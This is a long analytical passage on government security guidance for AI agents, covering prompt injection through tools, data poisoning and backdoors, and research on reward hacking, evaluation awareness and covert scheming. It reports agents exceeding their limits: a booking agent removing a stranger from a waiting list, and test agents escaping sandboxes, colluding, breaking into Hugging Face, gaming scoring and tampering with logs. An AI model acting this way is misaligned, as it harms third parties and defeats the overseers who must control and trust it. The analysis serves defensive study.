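The most likely reason is that the readers have changed. An organisation that runs a purchased model on its own servers holds a copy of the weights, but many organisations with agents will use a model through another company's service, so they have no weights to protect. An attacker has little need to copy the model if they can direct the agent, which has access to users' requests, company data and credentials for other services. The agencies say that gathering these in one place makes the agent an attractive target.

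This does not fully explain the omission, since the guidance is also for developers, some of whom hold the weights of the models they use. The agencies recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, which helps against tampering but does not prevent theft of the weights. A developer worried about theft has to follow the link to the April 2024 text.

The 2026 guidance also gives no advice on technical debt, doesn't ask for free audit logs, and says little about retiring agents. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which builds on the 2023 guidelines, adds a fifth stage for the disposal of models and data. The six agencies list the code as a resource but keep to four stages. Their closest advice is to periodically compare the register of approved agents with the agents actually running, which should at least reveal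 any left on by mistake.

Most of the guidance's additions concern systems that take actions. It recommends that developers test an agent at different levels of autonomy, with different tools, and with and without other agents present. Operators should extend the agent's access in phases and withdraw it after failures. They should also regularly test whether the agent can get around its own safeguards, a precaution that appears in neither of the earlier texts.

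The agencies still name secure by design among the "proven principles" that organisations should apply to agents, but they do not repeat the 2023 statement that providers should take responsibility for their users' security. It is reasonable to ask more of operators now, because they decide which files and accounts an agent can reach. However, they know no more about the inside of the model than the hospital did in 2023. The agencies warn that agents are opaque and that a compromised component can be very hard to detect, so the original case for putting the burden on providers still applies.

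### The update agent and the firewall logs

The agencies' 2023 guidelines already advised providers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, such as changing files, and to add fail-safes outside the component if necessary.

In 2026 the agencies describe an organisation that did not do this. The organisation has given an agent that installs security patches on company devices broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network, and its logs may be the only record of an intrusion. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion no matter who asks.

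The agencies classify this scenario as a behaviour risk, though the agent does what the user asked. The failure is at least as much one of access control. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. The agencies use the term for a different scenario, in which an agent approves purchases.

The 2026 guidance contains several controls that would have prevented the deletion. The most dependable is to isolate the agent so that it has no write access to logs. The system's permissions would then block the deletion however the insider worded the request, even if the agent tried to carry it out.

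Least privilege should have the same effect, but it is harder to apply here than it sounds. A program that installs patches often needs permission to change important system files, so even a carefully limited update agent would have a good deal of power. The organisation would have to work out which files patches need to change and deny the agent access to the rest.

The agencies recommend verifying callers against user groups, which would have stopped this insider because the system could have refused anyone outside the IT group. A dishonest member of that group would still pass the check, so the agencies also recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. This works as long as someone other than the insider does the review.

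Filters would probably have helped least, because the request contains no suspicious code and tidying up logs sounds like routine maintenance. The agencies also suggest using a second agent to compare new tasks with company policy. That agent might flag the logs as unrelated to the patch, or it might accept the request, as the first agent did.

Much of this protection was available before 2026. A provider following the 2023 guidelines would have limited the agent's actions and treated logs as sensitive data whose integrity needs protection. An operator following *Deploying AI Systems Securely* would have kept backups that nobody could alter, "especially log data". The insider could still have deleted the working copy, but investigators would have had the backup. The 2026 guidance adds specific rules on agents and logs. These are easier to follow than the 2023 advice to apply "appropriate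 restrictions", which leaves the provider to decide what is appropriate.

### Whether AI security is ordinary cybersecurity

All three texts treat AI systems as software that organisations should protect with the methods they use for other software. In April 2024, NSA and its partners wrote that "AI systems are software systems" and recommended that whoever is accountable for an organisation's cybersecurity should also be accountable for its AI security. In 2026 the agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advise against treating AI security as a separate discipline. The 2023 guidelines qualify this view with a section on why AI security is different, and they present the new weaknesses of AI as something to consider alongside the standard threats.

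Two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, made the fullest case for the premise in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They point out that attackers already have well-practised ways into the conventional parts of an AI system. An attacker who wants to change a model's output could craft a deceptive input, but could also break into the server the model runs on. In their view, problems specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. They concede that such problems exist. For example, an image altered so that a model misreads it is similar in concept to other malicious input, but in practice it needs different defences.

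The firewall scenario partly supports them, since ordinary access controls would have protected the logs. But the agent was easier to misuse than an ordinary patching program would have been, because it accepts any request that someone can put into words. A patching program accepts a fixed set of commands, and cleaning up the firewall logs is unlikely to be one of them.

The best argument against relying too heavily on the comparison with other software comes from NCSC-UK, one of the six agencies. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, warned security professionals against treating the two attacks as alike, a mistake he had often seen them make. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website pastes a customer's surname into a database command. An attacker can type SQL instead of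 a name, and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. CISA and its partners recommended this technique in their first secure-by-design guide.

David C argues that prompt injection, though it looks like the same problem, has no equivalent solution. An LLM predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text it has received so far, with no separate channel for commands. Developers can mark outside material as data or train the model to prioritize its operator's instructions, but these methods only make an attack less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can always reword the attack.

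Programmers can repair a conventional program that misuses its privileges on behalf of the wrong person, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that developers should concentrate on limiting the damage.

If he is right, part of the reasoning behind the secure-by-design approach does not apply to prompt injection. CISA and its partners based the approach partly on the observation that many vulnerabilities share a few root causes that makers can remove. The root cause of prompt injection is the way an LLM processes text, and a provider cannot remove that without replacing the LLM. The provider can only use the fallback in the 2023 guidelines, which is to warn and advise users. The operator, who decides what the system can reach, then has to do more of the security work.

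AI security is still part of cybersecurity. David C's remedies are mostly familiar: limit what the system can do, enforce the limits with conventional software, and log enough to notice an attack. The UK government took a similar position in its code of practice. It justified a separate code by saying that AI has "distinct differences to software", but defined AI security as a subset of cybersecurity.

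The 2026 guidance does not mention David C's argument but addresses it indirectly. The agencies accept that securing agents takes AI-specific measures as well as traditional ones, and that rules designed for people do not always work for agents. They also recommend using safety engineering methods to find dangerous interactions across a whole system. But they argue that autonomy and complexity amplify conventional risks, which makes established measures such as access management and incident response more important for agents. An organisation can restrict an agent's access without first making its model reliable.

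That is a good answer on permissions, but the guidance is less helpful on which controls deserve most trust. The agencies recommend prompt-injection filters, a clear hierarchy of instructions and a second agent as a checker in much the same form as removing write access to logs. By David C's reasoning, a determined attacker may get past the first three with the right wording. NCSC-UK co-authored the guidance less than five months after publishing his post, and readers would benefit if it distinguished those three controls from removing access.

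Later official advice has stayed with established methods. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in August 2026 NCSC-UK urged organisations to use oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing (running an agent in a sealed-off environment). The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announces advice on the harness, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. Townsend's (2026) *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* reports that in October NIST, CISA and NSA listed ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, which are also the usual steps for handling a conventional cyberattack.

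Attacks are difficult to prevent when they need only the access that the agent's job requires. An assistant that answers a company's email must be able to read messages from strangers and send replies. A hidden instruction in one message could make it send a confidential document to an outsider, using only permissions it is meant to have. David C favours reducing an LLM's privileges to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. The assistant would then lose access to confidential documents while it handled a stranger's email, which would make it less useful. If the remaining risk is still too great, he suggests that the task may not suit an LLM.

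## Data, suppliers and tools

An AI system with restricted permissions can still produce bad results if it learned from corrupted data or depends on a faulty component. The allied agencies issued two joint publications on these risks before they wrote about agents. Both mainly recommend checking data and components before they enter the system. That is harder with an agent, which keeps taking in new data and sometimes new tools while it works.

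### The origin of data

*AI Data Security*, which NSA and its partners published in May 2025, starts from the fact that a machine-learning model learns its decision rules from data. Someone who can change the data can change the decisions without touching the code. For example, if a bank trains a model on past payments to spot fraud, and an attacker adds fraudulent payments labelled as legitimate, the model may learn to let similar ones through.

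The agencies' main defence is provenance, a record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. The organisation computes a hash of each dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The original carries a digital signature, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. A ledger that people can add to but not edit records the history. These measures can show that a dataset has not changed since someone signed it. They cannot show whether anyone tampered with it before publication, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out in its supply-chain guidance.

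Datasets gathered from the web are especially exposed to poisoning. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the pictures, so that the next developer downloads something the list's curator never saw. NSA and its partners report that gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Curators can guard against this inexpensively by publishing a hash for every item, which lets developers discard any download that does not match.

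Wikipedia releases copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy and have them included before volunteers notice. According to an analysis the agencies cite, an attacker could poison as much as 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order, or freeze edits until somebody has reviewed them, although reviewers may miss subtle changes. Pages that a developer collects directly from the web have no curator and no original version to hash. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check such data properly to avoid it for now.

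Most organisations never train a large model themselves, so they have to trust the developer that did. The agencies suggest asking for a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate offers fairly weak assurance because poisoned data can go undetected, and the agencies admit they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering it out.

The agencies also cover data drift, in which the data a system receives comes to differ from the data it learned from. After a merger, for example, staff may start opening different files, and a security model may flag them as intruders. The agencies say that, as a rule of thumb, gradual changes in performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. But one of their examples of drift, a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt, and a patient attacker could poison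 data slowly. An operator would therefore have to investigate either kind of change.

### Models, libraries and services

The supply-chain guidance extends the same concern to everything else an organisation gets from outside. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests questions to ask a vendor, such as how the vendor knows that nobody has compromised a saved model.

One danger of model files is that some formats can carry ordinary malicious code, which runs when someone loads the model. In 2025 researchers still found such files on popular sharing platforms, where security checks had not flagged them. Formats that store only the model's weights and cannot run code largely solve this problem, and the centre says they rarely have significant downsides.

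The second danger is a backdoor in the model itself. The model behaves normally until it meets a hidden trigger, so it may pass every routine test. A safer file format does not protect against this. The centre recommends choosing reputable providers, though it admits this does not remove all the risk. It also recommends keeping a registry of the model versions the organisation has tested and approved, and testing each new version before adding it.

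AI software usually depends on many libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. In 2024 an attacker compromised an AI library, and people who installed it also installed software that mined cryptocurrency. Other attackers publish packages with names close to popular ones, hoping that someone will mistype a name and install the wrong package.

When a supplier runs the whole system as an online service, the customer can inspect little of it and depends heavily on the contract. The contract can give the customer a right to audit, restrict the supplier's use of the customer's data for training, and state who is responsible for each security measure. The centre warns that vague agreements about these responsibilities can leave gaps that neither side covers.

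### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, including the components inside those components. It usually gives each one's name, version and producer. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, an organisation with SBOMs can search them to see which of its products contain that library. Without SBOMs, it may have to ask every supplier.

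The May 2026 guidance tells organisations buying agentic systems to consult CISA's *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025), which was a draft for public comment. The final version, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), came out on 29 July under the names of 18 agencies, including every agency that wrote the May guidance except NCSC-UK. It calls for a hash of each component and a new SBOM with every new version of the software. It says AI systems may need further entries but does not add any.

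The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of agencies from the G7 countries, has worked on those entries. Its *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the agent guidance lists, set out the idea. The group published the detailed list eleven days after the guidance appeared (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). A hospital that received such an SBOM could see which models a product contains, which earlier models they derive from, where the training data came from and whether it included medical records.

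The working group's examples include the tools a system uses and the protocols agents use to communicate. The group considered adding an entry for a system's level of autonomy, which would help a buyer judge the damage a compromise could do, but decided against it. One reason may be that countries could deal with autonomy through their own safety rules. The group also states that an SBOM is not enough by itself and that organisations need to connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

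### What an agent takes in while it works

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises isolating and testing outside data before use. This works well for a dataset that arrives once, but an agent that searches the web may take in dozens of new pages during a single task, and it needs them immediately.

Attackers can also reach the LLM through a tool's description, a short text that tells the LLM what the tool does, and through the replies the tool returns. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in the 2026 guidance that a tool can send "potentially arbitrary instructions" back to the LLM. A weather service, for instance, could return the forecast with an added sentence telling the agent to forward its user's files. This is prompt injection through a tool the organisation chose to connect. The agencies recommend checking replies for malicious instructions, but this has the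 same limits as other filters against prompt injection.

They also warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They cite no study, but *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) had already provided evidence. When researchers added to a tool's description the claim that more than 10,000 users worldwide trusted it, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the tool about 1.25 times as often as the same tool without the claim. The edit made almost no difference to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

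*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), published later in May 2026, reported a more careful test. Wang had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of tools, and fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Combining several kinds of empty praise, such as calling a tool "world-class", raised the tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. Praise also led the models to choose tools that could not do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, the smaller model picked it in 16 percent of trials without praise and 51 percent with it. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much it was praised.

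These results support the agencies' advice to write tool descriptions in a consistent format without persuasive language. The smaller model chose the capable tool 49 percent of the time when descriptions mixed limits with praise in prose, and 88 percent of the time when they put the limits in separate fields and left out the sales text. A consistent format doesn't remove every bias, because the models chose the first of two identical listings far more often. Wang therefore also suggests that tool directories randomise the order of their listings.

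### Faults in set-up and structure

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term "design and configuration risks" for mistakes an organisation makes when setting up an agent. The organisation may connect an outside component that has more access than intended, or work from an outdated list of what the agent can use. It may also check the agent's permissions only at start-up, so the agent can keep using a permission that an administrator has since withdrawn. Poor separation between agents makes each of these mistakes worse, because an attacker who takes over one agent can move on to the next.

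Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. One is "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name. Attackers have long done this with software packages, but here an agent may select the malicious version without a person reading the name.

Errors can also spread from agent to agent, and testing each agent alone might not reveal the problem. In the agencies' example, a small flaw in how several agents divide work makes them replan repeatedly and pass vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents begin to hallucinate, and others accept their output as true. One agent then selects a malicious tool, which injects instructions and compromises a second agent. The other agents trust messages from their peers, so false information spreads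 and the attacker reaches sensitive documents.

Messages between agents also need protection. An attacker on an insecure connection could read or alter them, forge new ones, or record a genuine instruction to pay a refund and send it again. The agencies recommend checking each message's integrity to detect alterations and its freshness to detect repeats.

### The customer-support scenario

The agencies illustrate design and configuration risks with an organisation whose agent sorts customer-support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up.

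Least privilege could have stopped this attack. A scheduler probably needs access to a calendar and some contact details, and there is no obvious reason to give it access to account functions. The agencies also recommend confirming that a component comes from a trusted source and is up to date, then recording it in a registry. Those checks help against a component that is already malicious, but this one may have been sound when it arrived.

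An attacker then compromises the scheduler, but the agencies do not explain how. If the attacker used a known flaw in one of the scheduler's libraries, an SBOM could have shown the organisation that it was exposed, and a patch would have fixed the flaw. An SBOM would not have helped against an unknown flaw or a stolen password.

The agent still relies on authorisation decisions it stored earlier, which lets the attacker use sensitive account-management functions. The control for this step is the zero-trust check on every request, at a central point that applies the organisation's policy. The policy has to consider more than the agent's identity, because the agent is genuine, and if the rule simply lets it change accounts, a fresh check will produce the same approval as the stored one. A better rule might also require an open ticket from the customer whose account is about to change.

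From there, the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Segmentation, which puts the agents in separate parts of the network with few connections between them, would block or at least restrict this route. The agencies also recommend mutual authentication, in which both sides prove their identity before they communicate. That keeps out an impostor, but an attacker who controls the real support agent can still pass the check. The refund agent therefore needs its own limits on what it accepts. For example, it could accept a refund request from the support agent but reject a change to the bank account that receives the money.

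The attack ends with stolen data and manipulated payments. A person who had to approve large refunds might have caught the payments, but not the data theft. As with the firewall logs, the controls in conventional software would hold even if the attacker had deceived the LLM.

### Whether approved lists can keep up

The agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly checking that these are secure. They also warn that tools and agents can load new packages while they run. A strictly enforced list blocks unfamiliar tools, but it also removes some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. That loss is fairly small for an agent with one narrow job, which is the kind of use the agencies favour.

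Changes behind an approved name are harder to track. A tool that runs on its supplier's servers can change without the customer installing anything. CISA and its partners acknowledge that cloud software changes so often that issuing a new SBOM each time might overwhelm both supplier and customer. In a "rug pull", an attacker offers a harmless tool and changes its definition after the customer has approved it. The customer could store a hash of the approved description and block the tool if the description changes, much as *AI Data Security* recommends for datasets. The 2026 guidance calls for integrity checks on an agent's task definitions but does not extend them to tool descriptions. A hash check on the description would still not cover the tool's replies, which are supposed to differ each time.

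Malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description can do harm even if the tool's code is clean. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this tool description poisoning in *When the Manual Lies*. The agent reads the description when it plans, but a scan of the code would miss the instructions.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often tool poisoning attacks work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. The researchers tested 45 attacks on 18 models, using 11 frameworks (software kits for building agents) and one direct connection with no framework. Each agent had access to a legitimate set of tools and a malicious set, and the tools actually ran.

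The attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of the tests. In most of these cases, the evidence was that the agent called the attacker's tool. A secret reached the researchers' collection server, confirming theft, in only 12 percent of the successful attacks, or about 3 percent of all tests.

The choice of model made the largest difference. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 percent for Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the prompt injection but still carried out its instructions. Most frameworks had little effect, and the researchers found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions in any of them. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 percent, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which also blocks some look-alikes.

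A scanner built on the usual recommendations rejected only 20 of the 45 attacks, along with about 7 percent of harmless descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli also sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all of them. They conclude that "no layer of the stack claims ownership of agent security". This falls well short of the 2023 principle that each provider should take responsibility for the users further down the chain.

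Better defences may be possible. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that a method called isolated planning made the success rate of poisoned descriptions negligible while barely reducing the usefulness of most models, but the tests used older models such as GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues propose that agents detect and reverse their own malicious actions. This could restore a changed file but not recall a secret the agent had already sent.

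The 2026 guidance gives no advice on comparing models by their resistance to these attacks, though the measurements suggest that buyers would benefit from it. The case for approved tool lists also remains strong, because Shaikh and Montaruli assumed that the victim had already connected the malicious tools, a mistake that a well-kept list should prevent. An organisation that lets an agent find its own tools loses that protection and depends much more on the model to resist attacks.

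## What agents add: access of their own and unexpected behaviour

An agent with clean data and approved tools can still do harm if someone else exploits its access or if it goes about its task in a way nobody expected. The May 2026 guidance adds the most to the earlier joint publications in its treatment of these two problems.

### Access to the system and access by the system

The earlier publications are mostly about protecting an AI system from people, with advice on logins, user access and the theft of model weights. The main exception is the advice in the 2023 guidelines to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger.

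An agent also logs in to systems itself, using its own accounts, keys and permissions much as an employee does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that these privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. Their examples include a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies call this excess access "privilege compromise", which is slightly misleading because a configuration mistake can give an agent too much access with no attacker involved.

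Excess access becomes dangerous when someone finds a way to use it through the agent, as the insider did with the update agent and the firewall logs. This problem is called the confused deputy, a name that comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to the directory that held the computer's billing records. A user without that permission told it to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills because it did not check whether the user was allowed to write there.

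### The procurement agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the idea to an organisation whose agent approves purchases and corresponds with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it.

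An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The agencies do not say which tool, but suppose it converts currencies. A reviewer would probably rate the converter harmless because it has no access to contracts. But the agent reads the converter's replies, so the attacker can insert a request into one of them, for example to change the bank account on a supplier's contract. The agent is allowed to edit contracts, so it makes the change. It later approves a payment to the new account, which triggers no alert because approving payments is this agent's job.

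The agencies write that the attacker inherits the agent's privileges. In this version, the attacker can use those privileges without ever holding the agent's keys, by making requests that the agent carries out under its own name. The audit logs then show a trusted agent making an ordinary payment, which delays discovery.

The agencies treat the theft of an agent's credentials as a related but separate risk. An attacker can steal them if the organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them carelessly. The attacker can then pose as the agent and bypass the guardrails on its behaviour. Detection tools may miss this too, because they look for unusual activity and the account seems to belong to a legitimate agent.

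### Identities, registries and short-lived keys

The agencies' first remedy is to give each agent its own identity. The guidance asks developers to build each one as "a distinct principal", a party that other systems can recognise and give permissions to, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. If ten agents share one account, nobody can tell from the logs which one made a payment, and cancelling the account stops all ten.

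A registry links each identity to an authorised role, and any agent or key missing from the registry gets no access. Credentials should expire when a job ends, and for high-impact actions the system should issue them only when they are needed. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges. If it delegates work to another agent, any permissions it grants should have a time limit and be recorded. Before every request that uses special permissions, the agent should present a fresh cryptographic proof of its identity, and a central service should decide whether to allow the request.

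These measures work better against a thief than against someone who has tricked the genuine agent:

| Control | Attacker has stolen the agent's key | Attacker has tricked the genuine agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Confines the theft to one agent's access | Shows which agent acted, but does not stop it |
| Registry of approved agents | Lets the organisation remove the stolen key once it knows | No effect, since the agent is on the list |
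| Short-lived credentials | The key soon stops working | Little effect while the job continues |
| Check at every privileged call | Can block a thief who cannot produce a fresh proof | Helps only if the rule examines the request as well as the agent |

The procurement organisation would therefore have to rely mostly on narrower permissions and better rules for protection. It could let the agent approve invoices but have a different system change suppliers' bank details. The central check could block any payment to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past week until somebody had confirmed the change with the supplier. The agencies also suggest dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as one that reads and one that acts. This would help if the reading agent could pass on only a fixed set of fields, such as an amount and an exchange rate, because free text might include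 the attacker's request.

These controls bring back some of the delay the organisation tried to avoid by granting broad access. Someone has to write the rules, and a rule that is too strict will hold up legitimate payments.

The guidance overstates what mutual transport layer security, a standard form of mutual authentication, can do. The agencies recommend it and say it ensures non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. It lets each side verify who it is talking to at the time, but the two sides protect their messages with shared keys, so a recording of the conversation does not prove to an outsider which side wrote each message. Digital signatures on individual commands provide that proof, and the agencies recommend those separately.

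A signature still correctly shows that the procurement agent sent the command, but an investigator looking for the cause would need to know what the agent had read beforehand. The agencies' advice to log which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved may be more useful, since those records could lead the investigator to the currency converter.

### Behaviour that nobody asked for

In the procurement case, an attacker was directing the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also describe agents that cause problems without an attacker, a risk the earlier joint publications barely discussed.

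The agencies use "specification gaming" to describe an agent finding a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves its goal but defeats the goal's purpose. In their example, an organisation tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates because installing them requires a reboot. Uptime improves, but the system becomes easier to attack. Elsewhere, the agencies give "Minimise downtime for this server" as a typical instruction, which could lead an agent to take the same shortcut.

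Over-optimisation is a closely related problem in which the agent pursues its goal to an extreme or unsafe degree because nobody has enforced clear limits. For example, an agent that cuts cloud computing costs might shut down idle machines and then the backups. The agencies do not distinguish sharply between the two problems, and many cases would fit both. They also mention simple misunderstanding, which is more likely when the task is vague.

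The guidance is worded more carefully on deception. It describes agents taking actions "humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive", which avoids claiming that an agent means to deceive anyone. Its examples include giving false information, hiding capabilities, misrepresenting actions to avoid being shut down, and concealing security flaws the agent has found. The last matters a good deal to organisations that use agents to find such flaws.

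The agencies also warn that an agent may behave differently under evaluation. They put "awareness" in quotation marks and explain that designers optimise agents to do well on important tests, so agents adapt to situations that look like tests, even when no test is under way. Good test results may therefore not predict how an agent will behave when a buyer puts it to work.

### Evidence from experiments

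The agencies cite no research for these claims and say little more specific than "some AI systems have demonstrated". Studies from 2025 support much of what the agencies say, but the models tested are now well behind the best available.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, looked for specification gaming by OpenAI's o3, meaning attempts in which the model raised its score by exploiting the task or the scoring code instead of doing the work. It found this in 0.7 percent of attempts on one collection of software tasks and 30.4 percent on a collection of AI research tasks. METR thought the rates differed mainly because the model could see the full scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked the model about this kind of behaviour, it answered that users would not want it, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. The figures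 include only the cases METR detected, and a business agent may have no score to exploit.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tested whether models can recognise an evaluation. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. This shows that models could often recognise a test when asked, but not that they would behave differently because of it.

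*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) addresses that second claim more directly. The researchers studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, across 26 evaluations with more than 180 settings. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13 percent of cases. The rate fell to 0.4 percent after the researchers trained it to reason about a set of principles against deception.

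Part of that improvement may not be real, however, because the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers made the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware. The true rate after training could therefore be higher than 0.4 percent. But the researchers built these settings to tempt the models, so the 13 percent figure is not an estimate of how often an office agent would deceive its employer.

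The agencies' claims about agents' behaviour are therefore reasonable as warnings, but the agencies don't say how common these behaviours are. Their advice to vary the timing and conditions of evaluations and to keep monitoring agents after deployment fits the evidence.

### The gym-booking agent

Two incidents in the following months tested the guidance in practice. On 10 August 2026 ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said in a notice the next day that the user had not explicitly approved this and the agent could not reverse it.

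The directorate called the incident an example of the goal misalignment described in the May guidance. It fits the definition of specification gaming well, because the agent got the user the class place they wanted but harmed a stranger in doing so.

The guidance's controls would have helped only in part. A rule that the user must approve any change affecting another customer might have saved the stranger's place, if the agent had recognised that its change would affect someone else. Least privilege is harder to apply, because the user could limit what the agent did with their own files and accounts but not what the gym's system would accept. The directorate therefore advises individuals to keep a person involved, especially where an agent deals with other people or outside services. It also advises organisations with online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate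 users properly, since agents may find and exploit weaknesses quickly.

The May guidance says much less about this second group. It is written for organisations that build, sell or run agents, but as far as the notice shows, the gym was only affected by someone else's agent. The case also raises doubts about the advice to use agents for low-risk tasks, because few people would have considered booking a gym class risky.

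### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second, much larger incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. Agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the agents reached the internet partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it had not intended to release.

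METR (2026) and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had been using an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had placed them in separate sandboxes, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

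According to METR, the models mostly seem to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The Australian centre's earlier explanation, given in July, was that they were trying to obtain the benchmark's solution. The benchmark may have encouraged the models' behaviour, because an agent with an impossible task can only fail or look for another route. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, METR estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way.

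Several passages in the May guidance describe behaviour much like that in the incident. The agencies had warned of agents that use hidden channels, alter logs and pass malicious plans to one another, "leading to large-scale coordinated misbehaviour". They had also recommended testing whether agents can get past communication barriers, and denying agents write access to logs.

The warning, under the heading "Rogue agents", begins with a single compromised agent and lists causes such as credential theft and supply chain tampering. At OpenAI, however, no outsider had compromised an agent. The agents were doing a task their developer had set, and they coordinated on their own.

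The incident also casts doubt on two recommendations. The agencies tell organisations to test agents in a sandbox before deploying them, which assumes that the agents cannot escape it. They also suggest having agents validate each other's outputs or jointly approve actions of moderate importance. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack, so agreement among similar agents may not be a reliable check. The investigators had a milder version of the same problem, because they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident, to read the transcripts. Comments on LessWrong quote a footnote in which METR describes an analysis that failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

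METR's findings have other limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, although related activity occurred before and after. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could not query the prototype. Some LessWrong readers argued that the investigation was not independent because OpenAI controlled access and could redact the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

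As the Australian centre pointed out, a hacking test with the safeguards off is also very different from using an agent to handle invoices. But the case was not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Later in July, agents in a British government institute's test of hacking ability took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and the institute needed about an hour to contain them. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that this test, too, had deliberately permissive conditions, including open internet access.

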